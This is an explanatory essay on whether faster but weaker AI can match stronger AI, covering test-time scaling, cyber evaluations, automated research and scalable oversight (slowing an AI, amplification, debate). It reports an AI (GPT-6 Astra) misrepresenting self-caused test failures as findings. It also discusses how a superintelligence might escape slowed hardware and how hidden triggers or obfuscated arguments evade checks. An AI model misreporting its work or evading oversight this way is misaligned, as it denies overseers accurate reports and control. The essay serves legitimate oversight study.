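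Suppose a model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and training raises its success rate on A to 90% but lowers its rate on B to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 300 attempts at each, the original model almost certainly solves A and has a 95% chance of solving B. Training gives the equivalent of a ninefold speed-up on A, but no number of attempts lets the trained model solve B.

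If Yue and colleagues are right, a reasoning model's predecessor could have matched part of its apparent improvement in quality with more attempts and a good verifier. However, they tested fairly small models and the training methods of early 2025, so the finding may not hold for newer ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original abilities if the training problems follow a planned order, called a curriculum.

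Yue and colleagues did find that distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, expanded what their models could solve. The chimpanzees in Zambia that learned to use the peanut dispenser likewise did so by watching others, after months of trying had failed.

### When more reasoning makes things worse

Experiments with independent attempts can't show what happens when a model continues from its own earlier work. Snell and colleagues trained a model to revise its answers, but only on examples in which the earlier answers were wrong, so it never learned to keep a right answer. When they simply let it continue revising, it changed about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones at the next revision.

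Such a model can't get far by thinking longer. Suppose each revision corrects a wrong answer 20% of the time and changes a right answer to a wrong one 38% of the time. After many revisions, the share of right answers settles at 0.20/(0.20 + 0.38), or about 34%, so a model that started at 50% would get worse. Snell and colleagues avoided this by keeping all the answers and choosing among them with a vote or a verifier, so that a right answer wasn't lost when the model later changed it.

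Reasoning models, which get much more training in writing long chains of thought, may handle extra length better. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight open models with 7 billion to 235 billion parameters, generating more than 30 billion tokens in all. They divided the reasoning models into two groups, short-horizon and long-horizon, according to how the quality of their reasoning varied with its length and the difficulty of the problem. No single way of using extra computation was best for every model.

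Models often write more when a problem is hard for them, so a link between long reasoning and wrong answers may not mean that the length causes the errors. A fair test would stop the same model at different points on the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues also found that a model's best result kept improving with its computation budget as long as it used the right strategy. More available computation therefore needn't hurt even when longer reasoning does, because a model can use it for something other than a longer chain.

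### Newer models gain more from large budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has found similar differences when testing how well models carry out simulated cyberattacks. In these tasks, a model takes a long sequence of actions and sees the result of each before choosing the next, which is closer to prolonged thought than making independent attempts is. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, with a tool that condensed the record of their earlier work so that they could keep track of it.

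Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens that might reach 30% at 50 million, which is about 5.4 points per doubling. If that rate continued, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens. At AISI's average cost of roughly $10 for 50 million tokens, an attempt would cost about $500, which is a lot for a routine test but not for important work.

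Older models gained less from extra computation. Before November 2025, many of them levelled off early because they lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from mistakes. Suppose an older and a newer model do equally well with 1 million tokens, but each doubling adds three points to the older one's score and six to the newer one's. If the newer model gets 16 million tokens, the older one needs 256 million to match it, an exchange rate of 16. If the newer one gets 64 million, the older one needs about 4 billion, and the rate rises to 64. The rate also rose for the older Stockfish in longer games.

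AISI warns that the pattern may not hold outside cybersecurity and cites results from METR, another evaluator, suggesting that it fails for some programming tasks. Raising the computation budget is also efficient only up to a point. The average computation per success first falls, because few attempts succeed quickly, and then rises as models keep using tokens after a mistake they can't recover from.

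One of AISI's tests was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to the blog monkfrom.earth, AISI's chart of the results shows that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview were still improving after 100 million tokens, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 stayed well below them at the same number of tokens. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three.

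*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. If every step were equally hard and a model couldn't retry, raising the reliability of each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough to go from three successes in ten to six. The same version was also the first model to pass a test involving industrial equipment, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A small improvement in reliability could explain that too, so a first success doesn't show that the newer model has a new kind of ability.

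The contrast was even sharper in December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest simulated network so far in every run they completed, while their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. Refusals are unlikely to explain Sol's failures, because AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards of all three models (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

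Sol's failures would be strong evidence against speed making up for lower intelligence if Sol had been given at least as much computation as the other models. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the typical time and cost for both Astra models but no budget for Sol. *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) calls Sol the control model, which suggests but doesn't establish that it was tested under similar conditions. Even under fair conditions, a short series of failures can mislead. A model with a one-in-ten chance of success on each attempt would fail twelve times in a row 28% of the time, yet it would need only about seven attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

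Greater speed could close the time gap between the two Astra models. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all 12 runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and costing a median of $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of its completed runs but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If GPT-6 Astra ran about 2.8 times faster, it would match its successor's median time, assuming it didn't spend much of those hours waiting for the network to respond.

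The gap between Sol and GPT-6 Astra was also less absolute on a broader set of tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hard security challenges and Sol solved 34, so Sol could evidently do some work of this kind. Plotting each model's success at several budgets would show whether Sol was still improving or had levelled off, which can't be determined from the totals.

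In *GPT-5.6 Sol can beat Factorio*, Madden (2026) had Sol play Factorio, a game in which the player gathers materials, builds automated factories and launches a rocket. Sol launched the rocket after 13.5 hours of game time, on a low thinking setting. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, had failed in Madden's earlier attempts. It hadn't used conveyor belts at all, and a factory can't easily grow without them.

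Sol's own factory was badly connected by the end, so Sol repeatedly carried supplies from one part to another. This extra work made up for the poor design, though it slowed the later stages considerably. Madden had turned off the game's enemies, so nothing attacked the factory in the meantime. The same solution might have failed under a deadline. Carrying supplies faster might have helped GPT-5.5 succeed too, but only if it had a plan that would eventually lead to a rocket.

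### Repeating mathematical discoveries with weaker models

A recent mathematical discovery would be a better test, because it requires a new idea and people can check the result. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for about 50 years. The conjecture is that if a network of points joined by lines stays connected no matter which single line is removed, it has a collection of closed loops that together use every line exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces do this, since each edge belongs to two faces.

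The proof took just under an hour and used 64 copies of the model working in parallel, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. Even if every copy was busy throughout, that is less than 64 hours of work by a single copy. A weaker model could easily be given a hundred times as many hours.

Part of the difficulty is getting a model to use the extra time. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* emphasises that OpenAI told the model not to give up. Another Scientific American article explains that a basic language model, left to itself, tends to call an unsolved problem too hard or invent a solution. Companies and researchers get around this by having other models check its work and send it back to try again.

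That article also describes a test with ten research-level problems that comes close to giving one model more computation. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. A system built around the same model by scientists at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University solved six or seven, at a significant cost. But when ChatGPT got stuck, it could consult other models, including Claude and Gemini. The improvement may have come from their different ideas as much as from the additional computation. Running ChatGPT alone for the same total cost would help separate the two effects.

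Nobody seems to have published an attempt to reproduce the cycle double cover proof with a weaker model and a larger budget. It would be fairly easy to try, because OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* contains the full instructions. The best models to test would be ones whose training ended before the proof appeared, since they couldn't have memorised it, and they would have to work without internet access. Researchers could give each model ten, a hundred and a thousand times the original computation, and vary how they split it between long chains of reasoning and separate attempts. They would also need a reliable way to check the proofs, because the extra computation might just produce more plausible mistakes.

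## Fast but less able researchers

Other people can check a written proof, but most research is harder to judge. Someone has to decide which questions are worth asking, wait for experiments, and work out what the results mean. A fast researcher with poor judgement might spend a thousand years of its own time on an unimportant question.

### Timed comparisons with human experts

In 2024 METR compared human experts with AI agents, which are models that can run programs and respond to the results. It used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks. One task was to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, meaning it gives a trained model further training. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. When both sides had two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, divided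 among several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, which was enough to win the short contests but not the long ones. Some of the agents' early lead probably came from the time people need to get to know unfamiliar code. After that, the experts gained more from each extra hour, much as the newer version of Stockfish gained more from longer games.

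The agents of 2024 are now long out of date. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot, people had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script with help from one of two randomly assigned Claude models. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The Opus 4.6 group would have had to work about 1.8 times as fast to reach that result in the same time. To match the Fable 5 group's eight-hour result, they might have had to work much faster still, especially if their progress was levelling off by the end.

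The research group Epoch AI tests models on work that is harder to measure than a script's running time. It gives them its own staff's tasks, including planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades them by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of these standards on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A faster GPT-6 Astra would have reached the same false conclusion sooner, unless it used the time saved to look for mistakes.

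*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. More time could in principle fix the reliance on first attempts, since a fast model can make many. But the models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they might often keep the wrong attempt. The averages exclude some work the models do well, because Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try.

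*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in the public models that METR tested. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet in METR's original results, the length of the tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long they take people, had been doubling every four months. One likely reason for the difference is that companies can easily train a model on problems with checkable answers, while nobody may know for years whether a new research direction was a good choice.

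### Waiting for the outside world

Even a researcher with excellent judgement has to wait for experiments. Suppose thinking takes up a share f of a project and waiting takes up the rest. If the thinking goes s times faster, the project goes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With f = 0.5 and s = 1,000, the project takes 0.5 + 0.0005 of its original time, so it goes about twice as fast. With f = 0.9, it takes 0.1 + 0.0009 of its original time and goes about 9.9 times as fast.

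| Share of the work that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

If a fraction f of the project's time can be sped up, the whole project can go at most 1/(1 − f) times faster. For a project that spends half its time waiting, nearly all the benefit comes from the first tenfold speed-up.

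Yudkowsky discusses particle physics, astronomy and pure mathematics as examples. A mathematician needs little from the outside world, so f is close to 1. A particle physicist may wait years for engineers to build an accelerator. An astronomer who wants to see how a star changes over ten years has to wait ten years, unless records already exist.

Yudkowsky replies that fast thinkers would extract more from existing data and build faster instruments. Both would reduce the waiting, which the formula treats as fixed. Suppose half of a project's time is waiting, and careful analysis of old data lets the researcher skip four fifths of the experiments. The waiting falls from 50% of the original time to 10%, and the greatest possible gain rises from twofold to tenfold. This is a good reason not to treat today's value of f as a permanent limit. But it also makes the quality of thinking more important,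 because someone has to find the answers in the old data or think of a better instrument.

Poor judgement has the opposite effect, since a researcher who chooses worse experiments needs more of them. Suppose a weaker researcher needs m times as much thinking and m times as much waiting as a stronger one, but thinks s times as fast. The weaker one then takes m(1 − f) + mf/s times as long, and the two finish together if s = mf/(1 − m(1 − f)). The table shows this speed for work that is 90% thinking.

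| Work the weaker researcher needs | Speed-up needed to finish at the same time |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | 2.25 |
| 5 times as much | 9 |
| 9 times as much | 81 |
| 9.9 times as much | 891 |
| 10 times as much or more | None is enough |

If half the work is waiting, a researcher who needs twice as many experiments would have to do the rest infinitely fast to keep up. Speed therefore cannot always make up for a moderate weakness in judgement.

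A laboratory with more equipment could run some experiments at the same time, but this costs more and doesn't help when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

### Choosing what to work on

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models judge AI safety research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from one to five. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept only strongly held preferences between proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

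They estimate that another researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and since several models took the test, the best score probably includes some luck. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the leading models of the time on other tests, scored near chance. Guessing could explain the results of almost all the models, and 92 pairs are too few to rank them reliably.

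Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, getting 69% right. If those pairs are part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues have some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. A consistent bias like this is hard to correct by thinking faster.

Repetition would help more if the mistakes are random. If a judge were right 60% of the time on every pair and made independent mistakes, a majority of 13 judgements would be right 77% of the time, so a 13-fold speed-up would let it match the researchers. If it always got the same pairs wrong, no speed-up would help. The TASTE scores alone don't show which case is closer to the truth.

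Another limitation is that the test measures agreement with researchers, not which proposals would have succeeded. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering. A proposal that most of them disliked could still lead to an important discovery. The models also only compared written proposals, whereas a fast researcher could try both ideas on a small scale before choosing, which would sometimes make up for poor judgement about the text.

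The benchmark *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares models' proposals with the papers that researchers later wrote. A proposal that matches none of these papers could still be good, since people may have overlooked the idea. But in a blinded comparison, experts judged the unmatched AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than unmatched papers by people, which makes it less likely that the models merely have different tastes. The people had already done the research in their papers, though, and this may have made it easier to describe convincingly.

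### When a score can replace judgement

Models with doubtful research judgement can still do useful research if each idea is quick to test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear, in small language models. Existing tests measured all ten.

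Five copies worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each copy read about earlier methods, proposed a new one, trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and received a score. It then posted the result for the other copies to read and tried again. The copies never saw the test questions and were not allowed to train the small model on a stronger model's answers.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The automated researchers' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Running a copy cost about $4 an hour, so five copies working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, not counting the chips for training. The human researchers received $150 an hour.

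The contest was uneven because the people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them. Suppose each human idea has a 10% chance of working well and each automated one has a 1% chance. A person with one idea has a 10% chance of success, while an automated researcher that tests 150 independent ideas has a 78% chance that at least one works well. A person who could also test 150 ideas would almost certainly succeed. The result shows that many tested ideas can beat one untested idea, which is the advantage a faster researcher would have, but it doesn't show that the models' individual ideas were as good as people's.

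The people's ideas were also easy to beat in some cases. On three of the seven problems, none of their ideas improved the scores without damaging the model's other abilities. On the other four, the automated researchers took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea.

Picking the highest of many scores exaggerates how good the best method is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about two points, the highest score would be about five points too high on average. Chen and colleagues guarded against this with a test that the automated researchers never saw and simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The best methods improved results on the hidden test for all ten problems and helped in nearly all the simulated conversations, so luck can't explain most of the improvement.

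In another experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs with a human researcher's idea and let the models choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. The choice of starting point apparently matters much less when a model can test an idea within the hour and drop it if it fails.

Access to other people's work seems to have mattered more. On one problem, the copies achieved 23% of the possible improvement when they could read one another's results and 17% when they couldn't. Removing the initial review of earlier research reduced the share from 29% to 21%. These figures come from single runs, so they are only suggestive, but they fit the earlier evidence that sharing knowledge helps more than repeating the same search.

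The method depends on short experiments. If each of 150 ideas needed a three-day trial instead of a half-hour one, five researchers working in parallel would spend 90 days on trials alone. Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to appear only when a model works for days at a time, and there may be no test for others. They worry that research on making AI safe could therefore progress more slowly than research on making it more capable.

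### Would fast, middling researchers speed up AI progress?

AI companies could soon run very large numbers of fast automated researchers. If these had only moderate ability, they might still greatly speed up the development of better AI, or they might mostly wait for experiments and pursue poor ideas. *AI 2027*, a forecast from April 2025, warned that without better selection of experiments, limited hardware and slow experiments would cause sharply diminishing returns to research.

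The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. This speedup estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

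Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The evidence also mainly concerns tasks with clear answers, where better research judgement might not show.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of overall progress. Models improve through larger training runs as well as better methods. Since AI mainly speeds up the search for methods, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, the pace of improvement in methods grows as the square root of labour, so labour must increase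 four- to nine-fold. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

If the true acceleration is 1.4 rather than two, then by the same reasoning it requires only about three times as much labour, before allowing for harder discoveries. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which is close to the estimate of ten. But in May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its sample size, questions and framing, and noted that people struggle to estimate such effects accurately. The staff's figure is therefore only weak support for the estimate.

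If thinking and experiments each take half the time, then under Amdahl's law, thinking a thousand times faster only doubles the pace of research. Under Cotra's square-root rule, a thousand-fold increase in labour raises the pace about 32-fold, and further increases keep helping. The square-root rule in effect assumes that researchers can always make up for scarce experiments by planning them better and learning more from each one, while Amdahl's law assumes that they can't do this at all. The truth is probably somewhere in between, depending on how good the researchers' judgement is.

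There is no clear sign of a limit so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts AI that can fully improve itself less than a year away, but accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. We can't infer much from a year of acceleration about what happens at a hundred or a thousand times today's speed, where Amdahl's law would matter most.

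The recent acceleration also bears on the argument, which Yudkowsky mentioned earlier, that self-improving AI will fizzle out. If achievement grew only as the logarithm of the work put in, going from a thousand researchers to a million would just double what they achieve, even if they were all copies of von Neumann. Anthropic's progress is some evidence against such steep diminishing returns in AI research, at least so far.

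Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up and recombining their work may hold back even millions of virtual researchers. This objection is stronger against adding researchers than against speeding them up. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, and likewise doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same gain by hiring.

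Weaker researchers can sometimes improve models slightly better than themselves. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the version trained on this data scored 65% on simulated tests of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. But the two models were close in ability, and Sonnet 5 had a score to aim for.

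Anthropic's recent progress also doesn't show what AI researchers could do alone, because people there still supply much of the judgement. A very fast AI system has to wait for people's decisions, just as it waits for experiments. If those decisions take up a tenth of the original working time, the work can speed up at most tenfold. Letting the AI make the decisions would remove that limit, but if its choices were poor enough to require ten times as many experiments, the laboratory could lose the whole speedup.

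## Whether fast, weaker supervisors can check a slow, stronger mind

If people delay a fast AI, they could let it make more of the decisions or slow it down until they can keep up. Vinge imagined prisoners who think a million times faster than their guards. Leong proposes the reverse, in which the cleverer mind thinks slowly and its less able supervisors have plenty of time to check its work.

### Slowing down the stronger mind

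Leong treats a system's total intelligence as its quality multiplied by its speed and by the number of agents working together. By this formula, an AI with ten times a supervisor's quality and a hundredth of the supervisor's speed has only a tenth of the supervisor's total intelligence. But the formula assumes what the proposal needs to prove, that some finite amount of extra speed can make up for lower quality on every task. Leong leaves that question open.

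Leong first suggested running the AI on hardware that nobody could speed up, such as computers made from DNA or chemical reactions. He expected it would still need to start its training on ordinary chips, so it would think fast during a period when supervision matters a great deal. A commenter thought it would be easier to slow down ordinary computers. Leong agreed that this would be good enough for experiments, but he worried that a superintelligence could escape more easily from slowed-down computers.

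Leong argues that running a superintelligence on slow hardware would give its supervisors time to align it, which means getting it to want what they want. He accepts that slow hardware alone would eventually fail to contain it, because with enough time it would find a way out and move to faster machines. An AI that needs a month of thought to escape would take 83 years at a thousandth of its normal speed. That delay is useful, but a month of the AI's work would also take 83 years, and the delay achieves little if the supervisors can't judge what the AI is doing.

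Supervisors often don't need to slow an AI down, because they can pause it instead. If it writes a plan in one minute and they need ten hours to check it, they can pause it for ten hours rather than run it 600 times slower. Slowing it down matters more when the AI has to keep acting, as in running a power grid. But a slow AI may do badly at such real-time tasks, as the model that played StarCraft did.

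Slowing the AI also doesn't make the supervisors faster. They still need ten hours to check the plan, so they can't finish if they have to decide within one hour. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who researches training AI with human feedback, both think a safety method is unworkable if it makes an AI a million times slower while rival projects run at full speed. Christiano thinks even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much.

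### More time instead of more copies

Leong wants to combine the slowdown with iterated amplification, a training method that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. It works roughly like this:

1. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer directly and breaks it into easier ones.
2. Copies of an AI answer the easier questions, and the person combines their answers.
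3. The AI trains on the results until it can answer the original kind of question by itself.
4. The person starts again with harder questions and copies of the improved AI.

For example, an AI might be unable to work out whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water, but it might correctly answer that a litre dissolves 360 grams of salt and two kilograms of sugar. A person who asks for both figures can work out that sugar dissolves nearly six times as well. After training on many such answers, the AI can make comparisons like this without help.

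If the person always asks five smaller questions, the AI learns in the second round to imitate a team of six people, and in the third a team of 31. By the ninth round the imaginary team has 488,281 members. If each member worked for a day, the team would do about 1,300 years of work, but nobody has to do it, because the AI has already learned to answer the smaller questions.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, such as working out where an item ends up after up to 64 identical shuffles. The AI learned almost as quickly as it did when trained on the right answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to break up questions, while training on the right answers took tens of millions of them. But a simple program took the person's place, so the tests don't show that people can break up realistic problems.

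The explainer *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* says that the person gets quick answers roughly as good as those they would have reached alone with more time. Amplification therefore already uses copies as a substitute for time. Leong would instead give one supervisor enough time to work through all the parts.

Giving one person more time should work at least as well as amplification, since Christiano says amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He imagines many people who have never learned calculus, each working for one day, who must together write a good textbook on relativity. None of them could learn relativity in a day, so they would have to write the book without any of them understanding the theory, which he thinks is a hard problem. One person with ten years could learn the theory before writing the book.

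But giving supervisors more time means each training example takes more work. If the AI needs 20,000 examples and each takes a person one day, the total is about 55 years of work. At a month each, it is over 1,600 years. Slowing the AI down doesn't reduce the total. Supervisors running as software could do the work faster, but someone would first have to make sure they were trustworthy.

### Yudkowsky's objection

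According to Leong, Yudkowsky's main objection to amplification is that alignment might not survive when many agents combine to make a smarter one. Leong thinks changing the AI's speed instead of the number of agents would avoid this problem.

This is a fair account of part of Yudkowsky's objection. He argues that a system can have bad aims even if all its parts have good ones, and compares the one-day workers to the man in Searle's Chinese Room. If the man doesn't know what the messages mean, he can't make the room order the food he likes. Likewise, good people who each handle a small piece of a plan can't make the plan good if none of them understands it.

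Yudkowsky agrees that people who lived much longer would partly solve this problem. But he adds that amplification works only if the minds involved could become very clever given unlimited time. His example is a Go program that chooses better moves the longer it runs. If its play eventually stops improving, training a network to imitate its longer runs won't take it past that level. More time therefore helps only if the supervisors' progress doesn't level off, and the threshold hypothesis assumes that people's progress doesn't.

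Yudkowsky's other objections don't depend on the number of agents. One is that an AI able to imitate people accurately enough for the method to work might already be dangerous. Christiano replied that he had never assumed that good parts make a good whole. He hoped to keep harmful aims from developing at any stage, partly by giving a smarter overseer access to the AI's internal workings. He accepted that most of the difficulties Yudkowsky raised were real, but thought other approaches to alignment would face many of them too.

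### When checking is easier than finding

Supervisors may not need to match an AI if they only have to check its answers. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to make 8,633 takes 24 divisions by trying each prime number in turn, but checking the answer, 89 and 97, takes one multiplication. If the factors were 20-digit primes, the same search would take more than 10^17 divisions, while checking would still take only one long multiplication.

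A supervisor could therefore check this answer even while thinking far more slowly than the AI that found it. The same is true of a completed sudoku or a fully written-out proof, since the supervisor can check each part against simple rules.

It is harder to check that something has no unwanted effects. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's cube. Anyone can run it and see that it works, but this doesn't rule out that it is also using the computer's memory chips to send radio signals.

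Speed sometimes helps with this kind of checking. Suppose a program misbehaves only when it receives one particular 64-digit binary number. Testing every such number at a million a second would take about 585,000 years, but a supervisor a million times faster could finish in seven months. With a 128-digit number, even the faster supervisor would take far too long. A supervisor who understood the code might find the problem without testing any numbers.

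### A weak judge and two strong debaters

Even when a judge can't check an answer directly, another AI might be able to point out its flaws. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose training two equally strong AI systems to argue before a human judge. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information.

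In their example, two systems recommend holidays. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point, but can understand both.

A debate can also settle questions that would take the judge far too long to answer alone. Suppose Alice claims that there are 82,026 prime numbers up to 1,048,576, which is one too many. She has to give separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If they add up to her original figure, at least one must be wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false total to challenge.

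Irving and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a judge whose number of steps is limited to a fixed power of the question's size. Alone, this judge can answer only fairly easy questions. With one adviser, it can also answer questions whose solutions are easy to check. With two perfect debaters, it can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if they take exponentially many steps. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge can do this while looking at very little of the debate, since the number of times it has to consult the transcript grows only as the logarithm of the question's size.

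In theory, then, good debaters can replace an enormous speed-up for the judge. But the theorem applies to debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes mistakes. If one debater is much stronger than the other, it may be able to tell lies the other can't refute. For real debates, Irving and colleagues also assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They suggest that debate may work for any judge above some level of ability, but they don't know whether people are above it.

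The judge must at least be able to follow the last step. Someone who doesn't know what a mathematical term means can often still see that a conclusion follows from statements that use it. A chimpanzee that can't follow any of the statements gains nothing from a debate about relativity, however slowly the debaters speak. Irving and colleagues also mention questions that require weighing many pieces of evidence together. A debate follows a single line of argument, so it may not suit such questions.

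An argument can also be wrong without either debater knowing where the mistake is. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. If an argument has a thousand steps, one of them wrong, and the judge has time to check 50 at random, the judge has a 5% chance of finding the mistake. A judge with 20 times as long can check every step. But if the argument has a trillion steps and one mistake, a judge a million times faster than the first has only a 0.005% chance of finding it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites recent work on the conditions under which debate works despite obfuscated arguments.

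Irving and colleagues tested debate with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network that could see only a few pixels of each picture. It identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, and 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. This shows that debaters can direct a judge to useful evidence. However, the judge lacked information rather than intelligence, and recognising a digit requires no difficult concepts.

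### Plans whose faults show only later

Checking an answer is not much easier than finding one when the only reliable check is to wait for its results. Christiano and colleagues give the example of economic policy, which people might be able to judge only by watching the economy grow for several years.

Slowing the AI down helps here in a way that speeding up its supervisors doesn't. Suppose an AI makes one policy decision a day and each decision takes five years to show its effects. It will make about 1,800 decisions before anyone sees the results of the first. At a hundredth of the speed, it will make only 18, so the supervisors can correct a mistake before the AI repeats it many times. But the economy gets a hundredth as many decisions, and the first mistake may be irreversible.

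### What experiments have found

Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. The most relevant experiments for Leong's proposal would give a weaker supervisor increasing amounts of time and measure how well it judged a stronger model. Two major studies of weaker models judging stronger ones varied other factors instead.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which models judged debates on nine sets of questions. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, and most of the judges were weaker models. The judges did better after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. When only the debaters could read the article that a question was about, most judges also did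 better with debate than on their own. When the judges and debaters had the same information, debate helped little or not at all, and the weakest judge did worse with it than on its own.

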